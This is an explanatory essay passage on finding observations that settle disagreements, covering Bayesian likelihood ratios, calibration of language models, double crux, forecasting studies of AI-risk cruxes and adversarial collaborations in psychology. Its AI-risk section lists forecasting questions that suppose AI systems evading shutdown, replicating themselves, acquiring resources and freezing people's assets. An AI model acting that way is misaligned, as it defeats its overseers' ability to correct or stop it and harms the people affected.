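# Training language models to find the observation that would settle a disagreement

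## What it takes for an observation to decide between two hypotheses

A discriminating test is an observation or experiment whose expected result depends on which of two or more rival hypotheses is true. Doctors look for one when two diseases fit the same symptoms, and scientists look for one when two theories fit the same data. Researchers are now trying to train language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to find such tests, and most of this work is from 2025 and 2026. Simple arithmetic can show whether a test discriminates, as in the example of a household dispute.

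### Two tests for one dispute

Ana and Ben share a flat where films stall on most evenings. Ana thinks the router is failing. Ben thinks too many households share the line into the building. Ana wants to stream a film over the wireless at nine tonight and see whether it stalls. She puts the probability of stalling at 0.9 if the router is failing and, when Ben presses her, at 0.8 if the line is overloaded. Ben would rather bypass the router by running a cable from a laptop straight to the modem, and see whether the film plays smoothly. They agree that the probability of smooth playback is 0.7 if the router is failing, because something else could go wrong that night, and 0.2 if the line is overloaded, because some evenings are quiet.

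Ana's test looks strong to her because her hypothesis makes the result very likely. Unfortunately Ben's hypothesis makes it nearly as likely. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version that covers any two rivals. With R for the failing router, L for the overloaded line and E for the result, it reads:

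$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid L)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(L)}$$

P(R) is the prior, the probability a person gives the hypothesis before seeing the result. P(R | E) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The fraction between them, P(E | R) / P(E | L), is the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other. For someone who starts out undecided, the possible results work out like this:

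| Result | Probability if router is failing | Probability if line is overloaded | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for the router, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film stalls over wireless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Film plays over wireless | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Film plays over cable | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Film stalls over cable | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 27% |

A stalled film over the wireless barely moves anyone. A smooth film over the cable multiplies the odds by 3.5. Ana's test is not quite worthless, since a film that played well would halve the odds on her own hypothesis, but an undecided person should expect that on only 15% of evenings. (Averaging over a test's possible results in this way leads to expected information gain, the usual score for comparing tests.)

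A large likelihood ratio alone does not make a hypothesis probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a randomly chosen American who was alive at the start of 2000. About 0.9% of that population died during the year. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who lived. Learning that the person was at least 75 therefore multiplies the odds that they died by about ten, but raises the probability to only 8.2%.

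Priors matter just as much when two people start far apart. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the router is at fault, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. If a film then plays smoothly over the cable, Ana moves to 93% and Ben to 47%, so Ben still narrowly favors the other explanation. Both have multiplied their odds by 3.5, so Ana's odds remain sixteen times Ben's. More evidence would close the gap in probability because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply. Three smooth evenings over the cable would put Ana above 99% and Ben at 91%. But if one odd feature of the laptop produced all three results, the tests would not be independent, and the second and third evenings would add almost nothing.

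The calculation also needs Ana and Ben to accept the same 0.7 and 0.2 while disagreeing about everything else. They often can, because people who differ over how probable a hypothesis is can still agree on how often a result occurs when it is true, and experimenters often design their studies so that such frequencies are known. The harder limitation is that a test discriminates only between particular hypotheses, and a rival that nobody has thought of may fit the result better than any on the list. For example, if a neighbour's equipment were drowning out the wireless signal, a film would play over the cable just as it would with a failing router, and even Ben's excellent test could not distinguish between those two explanations.

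### Measuring uncertainty, and trusting the numbers

Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* of 1948 supplied the standard measure of how unsure someone is across a whole list of possibilities. Shannon called it entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where each $p_i$ is the probability of one possibility. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain, and highest when all are equally likely: one bit for two even possibilities, two bits for four. An undecided flatmate therefore starts with one bit of uncertainty. A stalled film over the wireless leaves 0.998 of it, and a smooth film over the cable leaves 0.76.

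Entropy can also go up. Ben starts at 20% for the router, which is 0.72 bits of entropy. When the film plays smoothly, he moves to 47%, which is almost a full bit. Shannon proved that knowing one quantity never increases uncertainty about another *on average*, across all the values it might take, but a single surprising result can still make a confident person less sure. Someone who judged tests by how certain people feel afterwards would count this one as a failure, even though Ben learned something from it.

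All of this assumes that the probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 are accurate. If films play over the cable in 50% of homes with failing routers and 40% of homes with overloaded lines, the true likelihood ratio is 1.25 and the cable test is hardly better than Ana's. The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual description, that someone who gives a probability of 80% should be right 80% of the time.

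Calibration is necessary but not enough. Suppose a forecaster looks at many homes, half with each fault, and always predicts a smooth film over the cable with probability 0.45. If the original 0.7 and 0.2 are correct, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because 0.45 is their average. But the prediction is the same under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation can't help the forecaster choose between them.

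### Decisive experiments from Bacon to Platt

People hoped to find one observation that would settle a question long before the mathematics existed. In *The New Organon* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon called such observations "Instances of the Fingerpost", after the signposts that stand where roads part. They apply when the mind is evenly balanced between two causes, and Bacon noted that people have to look for most of them on purpose.

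Bacon's example of the tides shows how easily a test can seem decisive. Either the sea moves back and forth, like water rocking in a basin, or it rises and falls in place. If it rocks, high water on one side should mean low water on the other. Observers had reported high water in Florida and Spain at the same time, but Bacon saw that this didn't rule out rocking. Water arriving from the Indian Ocean could flood both Atlantic shores at once, provided some other sea was ebbing. So he proposed asking the inhabitants of Panama and Lima whether the tides on the two sides of the isthmus rise together. If they do, no other sea is left that could be ebbing, and the rocking theory must be rejected. He added that this conclusion assumes the earth doesn't move, which anticipates Pierre Duhem's more general objection that no experiment tests a hypothesis without background assumptions.

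Three and a half centuries later the American scientist John Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned the idea into a working routine. Platt wanted to know why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields, and put it down to a habit of applying the following steps to every problem, explicitly and in writing:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes will each, as nearly as possible, exclude one or more of them.
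3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.
4. Start again with the hypotheses that remain, dividing them more finely.

One of Platt's illustrations comes from organic chemistry. Attaching two further groups to a benzene ring should give five different compounds if the bonds around the ring alternate between two kinds, and three if the bonds are all equivalent. Chemists found three, and they only had to count the compounds, not measure anything precisely.

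In terms of Bayes' rule, Platt wanted results that have a likelihood of zero under one hypothesis, because such a result eliminates the hypothesis whatever its prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the extreme case of a more general rule that a result can refute a hypothesis almost as thoroughly if it is very improbable under that hypothesis compared with its rival. The general rule is more useful because most real disputes are closer to hypotheses that give a result probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 than to ones that make incompatible predictions, such as five compounds and three.

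Platt also borrowed a remedy for stubbornness from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had observed that people grow attached to a single explanation as parents do to a child. The remedy is to hold several hypotheses at once, which divides the attachment among them. Platt suggested asking of any theory, including one's own, what experiment could disprove it, and asking of any experiment what hypothesis it disproves.

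The essay is weak as history. It collects successes from fields that Platt had already picked out as successful, and it does not count the laboratories that followed the same steps and made no progress. Critics have since faulted both the history and the choice of model fields. The steps can still be good advice. The most important part for training is Platt's insistence that the method is "not a lucky knack but a system that can be taught". A later appreciation, *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference*, singles out this point as the reason the essay inspires new scientists.

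### Language models and how training changes them

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Shannon tried a crude version in the same 1948 paper, choosing each word only by how often it follows the word before, and got phrases such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Modern models take account of thousands of preceding words. They do this using billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by an initial round of training on an enormous body of text.

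Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's parameters for a narrower purpose, often using a smaller collection of examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to imitate. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. In one common form, the model answers the same request several times, and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. If a model proposes four tests for Ana and Ben that score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the 0.9 proposal more likely and the 0.4 and 0.2 proposals less likely, and leaves the likelihood of the 0.5 proposal unchanged. If all four had the same score, training would have no basis for favoring any of them.

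A model can learn to find tests that distinguish between two hypotheses by training on scores for the tests it proposes, so nobody has to write down the best test in advance. But this training makes the model more likely to propose any kind of test that scores well, including those scored highly by mistake.

If the scores rest on a model's probabilities, the model's calibration matters, and language models have a mixed record on calibration. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be too cautious on easy ones. Asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they averaged 34% confidence when the true probability was under 10%.

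ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave fifteen models, most of them newer, 200 private multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so that lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% earns 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but this is a thin result, since it and the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103 to three decimal places. The five models below the guessing line are better evidence that accuracy and calibration come apart. Both studies asked models how sure they were of their own answers. Predicting what an experiment would show if a hypothesis were true, including one the model rates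 as unlikely, is a different task, and good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over to it.

### The skills the task needs

Finding the observation that would settle a disagreement involves several tasks, and a person or a model can be good at one and poor at another.

- *Finding the crux.* A crux is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. If Ana and Ben are really arguing over whether to buy a new router, and Ben objects because he is short of money, the cable test could come out perfectly and change nothing.
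- *Predicting results under each hypothesis.* Someone has to supply the 0.7 and the 0.2. Ana has to work out what she would see if Ben were right, which is where people with a favourite theory tend to be careless.
- *Choosing the test.* Given the predictions, this is the comparison in the table above, together with the cost of each test. It also takes some invention, since nobody can choose the cable test until somebody has thought of it.
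- *Updating afterwards.* The result should move each person by as much as the likelihood ratio warrants. Ben could still fail here, by announcing after a smooth film that the line must have been quiet that night and staying at 20%.

Some research systems deliberately separate these jobs. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models human inquiry with a small pool of competing hypotheses, written in ordinary language and in code. A language model revises some of them after each observation, and the system then asks the question that best splits the pool. In a guessing game like twenty questions, the players already agree on what is at issue, and for most questions each candidate answer determines the reply, so they only have to choose questions and keep track of which candidates remain. Learning to play such games well therefore gives a model little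 practice at finding the crux of a disagreement or predicting the result of an uncertain experiment.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures updating alone, without having the model choose tests. It gives the model a scientific hypothesis and between one and sixteen earlier experiments with their outcomes, and asks for the probability p that the hypothesis is true. The study tracks how far each new experiment shifts the model's log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and calls this shift the weight of evidence. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the shift equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever the starting probability. Ana's move from 80% to 93% is smaller in percentage points than Ben's from 20% to 47%, but both are shifts of about 1.8 bits.

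## Finding the claim on which a disagreement turns

Before Ana and Ben test anything, they need to find their cruxes. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning in workshops, has a procedure for this called double crux. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both people and on which they also disagree. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, from the center's handbook, sets out five steps:

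1. Find a disagreement. Either one person believes something the other doesn't, or they hold it with different confidence, say 60% and 90%.
2. Operationalize it. Define the terms, and replace the general question with a specific case or a choice between actions.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists what would change their own mind, and they compare lists.
4. Check the candidate, which Sabien calls resonating. Each person imagines the claim settled, puts the consequence as an if-then statement, and watches for any reluctance to accept it.
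5. Repeat, going deeper until there is something to look up or try.

Suppose Ana says the flat needs better equipment and Ben calls that a waste of money. They narrow the question to whether to spend £80 on a new router this week. Ana would drop the idea if the router turned out to be working properly. Ben objects because he is short of money and blames the line. When Ana asks whether he would pay his half if the router were definitely broken, he says yes, so money is not a crux for him. The crux they share is the claim that the router is causing their internet to stall, which Ana believes and Ben doesn't.

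They try putting the claim in an if-then statement. If the router is causing the stalls, they will buy a new one; otherwise they will complain to the provider. Ben notices that he would still object to buying a new router if the old one failed only once a month, so they change "the stalls" to "most of the stalls". Neither of them can see directly whether that is true, so they repeat the process, asking what each would expect to observe, and arrive at the laptop, the cable and the film.

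For Sabien, the two people have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the router. For example, they might both accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. The procedure depends on both people wanting to find out what is true. Someone who wants to win has good reason to hide the real crux in a long list of minor points so that the other person spends time on those instead.

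### Beliefs with many supports

Critics of double crux object that many beliefs have no crux. Suppose someone opposes a tax rise for five independent reasons, each of which doubles the odds that it is a bad idea. Starting from even odds, they reach 32 to 1, or 97%. If a friend refutes any one of the reasons, they are still 94% confident, so none of the five is a crux even though all of them matter. Double cruxes should be rarer still, because both people must have the same crux. On this view, thoughtful people's opinions on hard questions usually rest on several independent reasons, and someone whose opinion depends on a single claim should be a little worried.

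A person also can't consistently be more confident in a conclusion than in its strict crux. If buying a new router is right only when the old one is at fault, and Ana is 80% sure that it is, she can't consistently be 90% sure that buying is right. People who are surer of a conclusion than of its supposed crux have named a strong consideration rather than a crux. The critics prefer to work openly with considerations. Each side offers the ones that move it most, the two sides rank them by how far opinions might shift, and they work down the list until the next item isn't worth the time.

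People who teach the method reply that disagreements depend on a single claim more often than this suggests, especially when two people want the same thing and disagree about what to do. That claim may be an assumption so basic that neither person states it. For example, two people can argue about open borders for an hour before one discovers that the other expects hardly any extra migration. The teachers add that a crux for only one person is still worth finding. The evidence for these views is not strong. Sabien acknowledges that the approach "has yet to receive formal study", and the evidence is mostly the impressions of instructors and workshop participants, who may remember successes better than failures.

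Sabien's first step already contains a better reply. If two people disagree when one is 60% confident in a claim and the other is 90% confident, then a second claim that would move someone from 90% to 75% can count as a crux. This covers people who hold a belief for many reasons, but it makes nearly every consideration a crux to some degree, so someone has to measure that degree.

### Scoring cruxes in the dispute over AI risk

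The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to measure it in a particularly persistent dispute. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven skeptics were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued on a forum and met in pairs by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

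The two groups hardly converged. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Outside events partly explain the fall to 20%, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited policy responses to AI, which was much in the news after the release of GPT-4. Most participants could summarize the other side's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

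Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The staff chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers used those two numbers and the person's overall estimate to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

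They then computed two scores. One measures how informative the answer would be to a single person. The institute calls it "value of information", but it measures changes in belief, whereas that term usually implies improvements in a decision. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. On average the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty, measured as entropy. Even the concerned group's best questions remove only about that much.

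The other score, "value of discrimination", compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a nearly perfect case. One person puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether AI will transform growth by then, so learning the answer would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

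The real questions did much worse. The figures below are medians, for individuals in each group or for pairs with one member from each.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / skeptics) | Uncertainty resolved (concerned / skeptics) | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | −5.35% |
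| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0% | −2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | −0.57% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 0% / 0% | +0.03% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% | +10.33% |

The evaluators in the top row are METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. This was the best crux for bringing people together. In the median pair, Blake, a skeptic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about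 19 points. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which the researchers combine into 22%.

Weighting the two gaps by that blended figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%. The two figures seem to differ because the researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then convert the percentage back into points. Either way, the best crux from two months of work would close about a twentieth of the gap, mostly because Yael would become less worried if nothing alarming turned up.

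The scores are so low partly because 2030 is a long way from 2100, and partly because people can't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average. If they did, they would already have changed it. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1%. And if two people agree on how likely a result is, the average gap between them after they learn whether it happened can't be smaller than the gap today, however much the result would move either of them. Blake and Yael can expect to converge only because they disagree about what the evaluators will find. This supports Sabien's requirement that the parties disagree about the crux as well as the main question. The cable test meets that requirement, since Ana expects a smooth film with a probability of 0.6 and Ben 0.3. The gap between them on the main question falls from 60 points to 47 if the film plays smoothly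 and 51 if it stalls.

The question in the bottom row of the table, whether alignment researchers will change their minds, is an example of a crux for only one side. It was the most informative of the 2030 questions for the concerned group, and the worst of all the questions for convergence. Most skeptics doubt that the researchers will change their minds, and would not change their own views at all if they did. If the researchers don't, the concerned group becomes more worried and the two sides end up further apart. The skeptics' best question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Both groups were mostly saying they would follow people whose reasoning they already trust.

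All these scores depend on people predicting their own reactions, which they seem to do badly. In the quick forecasts, the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they considered the question again in an hour-long exercise, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate with no such disaster. Concerned participants also tended to expect little effect from new policies, but several later lowered their estimates because of policy. With only 22 participants, many of the rankings could easily have been different.

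The choice of main question may have mattered more than the choice of crux. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450, so much of the dispute seems to be about speed.

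*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* also sees a problem with giving everyone the same list of conditional questions, because people who disagree often see the world differently. The essay suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of the other person's model and seeing what results. That could reveal a disagreement that no question on a common list would cover.

### Better questions, and a first check

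The institute also tried to get better cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a simple diagram of events that would make a final outcome more or less likely, with a number for how much each event matters. Interviewees usually traced a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates before 2100. They chose events they thought at least 10% likely and gave the probability of human extinction from AI if each one happened. A separate team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, adjusting thresholds so that neither a yes nor a no was almost certain.

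Eight superforecasters then judged the questions. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The best of these asks whether AI systems will take actions such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It would resolve 3.55% of the judges' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

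The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users weren't trying to find indicators of extinction. There were also only eight judges, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that asking people what would change their minds produces better questions than selecting them by popularity. The comparison doesn't show that these questions would bring opponents closer to agreement, because it measured only how informative they were to the judges, who were mostly skeptical.

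Most of the crux questions from both projects are still open, so nobody can yet check whether people will change their minds as they predicted. The institute has posted four of the most informative tree questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast the answers and the probability of extinction given each answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its skeptics from a 2022 tournament, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved so far. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions,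 and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Short-term forecasts will therefore not show whose long-term view to trust until 2030 at the earliest.

### Having language models look for cruxes

Interviews like these take a lot of expert time, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models for some of the elicitation and synthesis. A model can also start from what people have already written. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, uses a language model to extract claims from comments or interviews and group them by topic. For each topic, the model can then write a statement meant to split the participants into those who would agree and those who wouldn't.

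A statement that splits people may not be a crux, though. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, few questions divided the groups as sharply as whether the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The concerned group's median was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%. A tool built to find the most divisive claim would select this one, but it would be useless as a crux because the answer would not change either group's median estimate of catastrophe. To find a crux, the model also needs an estimate of what each person would think if the claim turned out true or false. People rarely write that down, so the model would have to elicit or predict it. Anyone evaluating such a tool should compare its choices with people's conditional probabilities, and preferably with how they react once the answer is known. Readers' agreement that a statement sounds central is a much weaker check.

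Observation may not be able to settle every crux. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the two camps' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Experiments can bear on the factual and causal premises. Two people who mean different things by "risk" need to agree on a definition more than they need a test, and if they disagree about what is worth risking, a test may not help at all. A model that extracts cruxes should therefore label them by type before anyone designs an experiment.

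Models have one advantage over two people looking for a crux on their own. A language model has in effect read the relevant textbooks, so it could propose a crux that neither person knows enough to name. A reader's comment on Sabien's essay describes people with no medical training using double crux to decide whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They kept looking for the answer among beliefs they already held, when they should have opened a textbook.

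The next step is to turn the crux into a question with a definite answer. There is some evidence that models can do this in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of web-searching language-model agents that wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions about real events and resolved them several months later. But the questions were meant for testing forecasters, so they didn't have to preserve what two particular people cared about.

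That can go wrong even when experts write the questions. Both groups in the AI-risk study thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. One question was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030. It scored zero for the median member of both groups. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another thought the answer depended entirely on who decided what counted as one.

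## How opposed researchers agree on a test before seeing the data

Arguments over what counts as a demonstration are easier to settle while nobody knows the result. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, write down what each side expects, and commit to publishing whatever they find. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the practice. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recounts that he was tired of the usual exchange of critiques and replies, in which hardly anyone admits an error.

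### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol, and later collaborators have added to it. In outline:

1. Each side restates the other's position and goes through the other's studies.
2. They agree on definitions and measures. Ana and Ben would have to decide whether a two-second pause counts as stalling.
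3. They write down predictions that differ. Each side also says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
4. They choose a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter keeps the written predictions, settles disputes over the design and controls the data.
5. They fix the analysis, preferably by preregistering it, which means posting a dated public plan before the data come in.
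6. They publish whatever happens, with everyone as an author. If one side backs out, the arbiter may publish with the other.

The second half of step 3 is easy to skip, but it probably matters most. If Ben writes in advance that he would explain a smoothly playing film by saying the line was quiet, Ana knows that the cable test won't change his mind, and they can add a check on how busy the line is. If he thinks of that excuse only afterwards, they will have spent an evening on a test that didn't settle their disagreement.

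Mellers and her colleagues also advise both sides to accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and to allow each side one more experiment afterwards. They recommend working quickly because delays lead to conflict.

Working with an opponent is much more trouble than preregistration alone, but the opponent can object to a test that favors one side. Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues argue in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that behavioral scientists have enormous freedom in how they measure a concept, and that rules about openness don't stop them from choosing a measure that protects their own theory. Ana could preregister her wireless test, follow the plan exactly and report honestly that the film stalled, and still learn almost nothing about whether Ben is right. Ben would have objected to the test before she ran it. American Scientist makes the same point,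 that preregistration helps mostly with reliability (whether repeating a study gives the same result) rather than validity (whether the conclusion is correct).

Tetlock himself, writing with Gregory Mitchell in 2009, pointed out that the method is most feasible where it is least needed. Researchers can use it fairly easily when they share standards of evidence and respect each other, but mostly can't when they disagree about what would count as a refutation and treat any concession as weakness.

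### Goal setting and a difference in the instructions

The first published case in psychology seems to be from 1988. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who both studied workplace motivation, disagreed about whether people commit more to a goal, and perform better, when they have helped to set it. Erez's experiments showed that they did, while Latham's showed little difference between those goals and ones an experimenter had assigned.

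With Edwin Locke as mediator, the two went through each other's studies looking for differences in procedure. Christopher Castille's retrospective for SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, lists five candidates:

- Latham's tasks may have seemed more important to the people doing them.
- Erez's participants discussed goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's dealt with one supervisor or experimenter.
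- The two gave different instructions.
- Half of Erez's subjects had set goals of their own before the experimenter gave them new ones.
- Erez worked in Israel, a more collectivist society than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

They planned two experiments, with two more in reserve, and ran all four at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. The main explanation for their conflicting results was the instructions. When Latham assigned a goal, he thanked people for taking part and told them that it was difficult but attainable. Erez told them only what score to reach and how many minutes they had. The three researchers called Latham's approach "tell and sell" and Erez's "tell". Goals assigned by "tell and sell" worked as well as goals people had helped to set. Participation had looked powerful in Erez's studies because she had compared it with goals assigned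 curtly.

Some of the other differences, such as whether people had set their own goals first, affected commitment but not performance. Task importance, group discussion and culture had little or no effect on either.

More data from either laboratory would not have resolved the disagreement, because each researcher would have kept giving their usual instructions. The two also discovered that published articles leave out many details of how an experimenter runs a study. A language model asked to reconcile two sets of papers would lack those details too, and would need both researchers to supply the exact words they said to their subjects.

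### Conjunction errors and the meaning of "and"

Kahneman's dispute with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig concerned a question about a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the mistake, known as a conjunction error, to people judging probability by resemblance, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller.

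The error also appeared when researchers asked how many women like Linda fit each description, as long as different people judged each one, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Hertwig suspected the wording, because "and" can add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". People who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give a larger number.

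Hertwig had some evidence from students in Munich. In groups of 30, they estimated that 132 out of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When the second description was instead "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the estimate was only 125.

Kahneman didn't accept this as a test between the two theories because he thought "who are" pushed people so strongly toward picturing a subset that the error would disappear under his theory too. Hertwig therefore proposed another phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted no error with this wording because it is hard to read as adding two groups, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

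Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Mellers and colleagues report these average estimates out of 100 women like Linda:

| Description | Experiment 1: with one other category | Experiment 2: alone | Experiment 3: with five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| The two joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| The two joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

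In the first experiment, each person also estimated how many of the women were high school teachers. The error appeared with both phrases, as Kahneman had predicted, but also with "who are", where both men had expected it to vanish. A second character, James, an artistic type who might be a Republican, produced no error with any phrase. The three suspected that the extra category was affecting the answers.

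Hertwig used his follow-up experiment to remove it. The error disappeared with "and are" and remained with "and", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman called this a complete surprise. In his own follow-up, Kahneman added five categories and asked people to rank them first. The error came back with both phrases, this time for James as well.

Each man could therefore produce his own predicted result by changing something that neither had thought important. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people don't judge by resemblance. They still disagreed about why the extra categories mattered. Kahneman thought comparing categories makes people picture a typical member, while a single question makes them read carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the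 estimate for "and are" almost unchanged, so an experimenter might create or remove the error by choosing which categories to include.

The experiments don't show which of these explanations is correct, because the third experiment also added the ranking task and used about 40 Berkeley students per group, while the second used about 96 from Ohio State.

The original question was whether people read "and" as adding two groups. A more direct test was to ask people to mark their reading on a diagram of overlapping circles, but Kahneman suggested this only in the discussion at the end. A model that proposed it at the start could have been more useful than any of the three experiments.

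Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). The error appeared for Linda but not for James. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, records the result as mixed and notes that the replication found no support for Hertwig's ambiguity explanation.

### Income and a measure of the wrong thing

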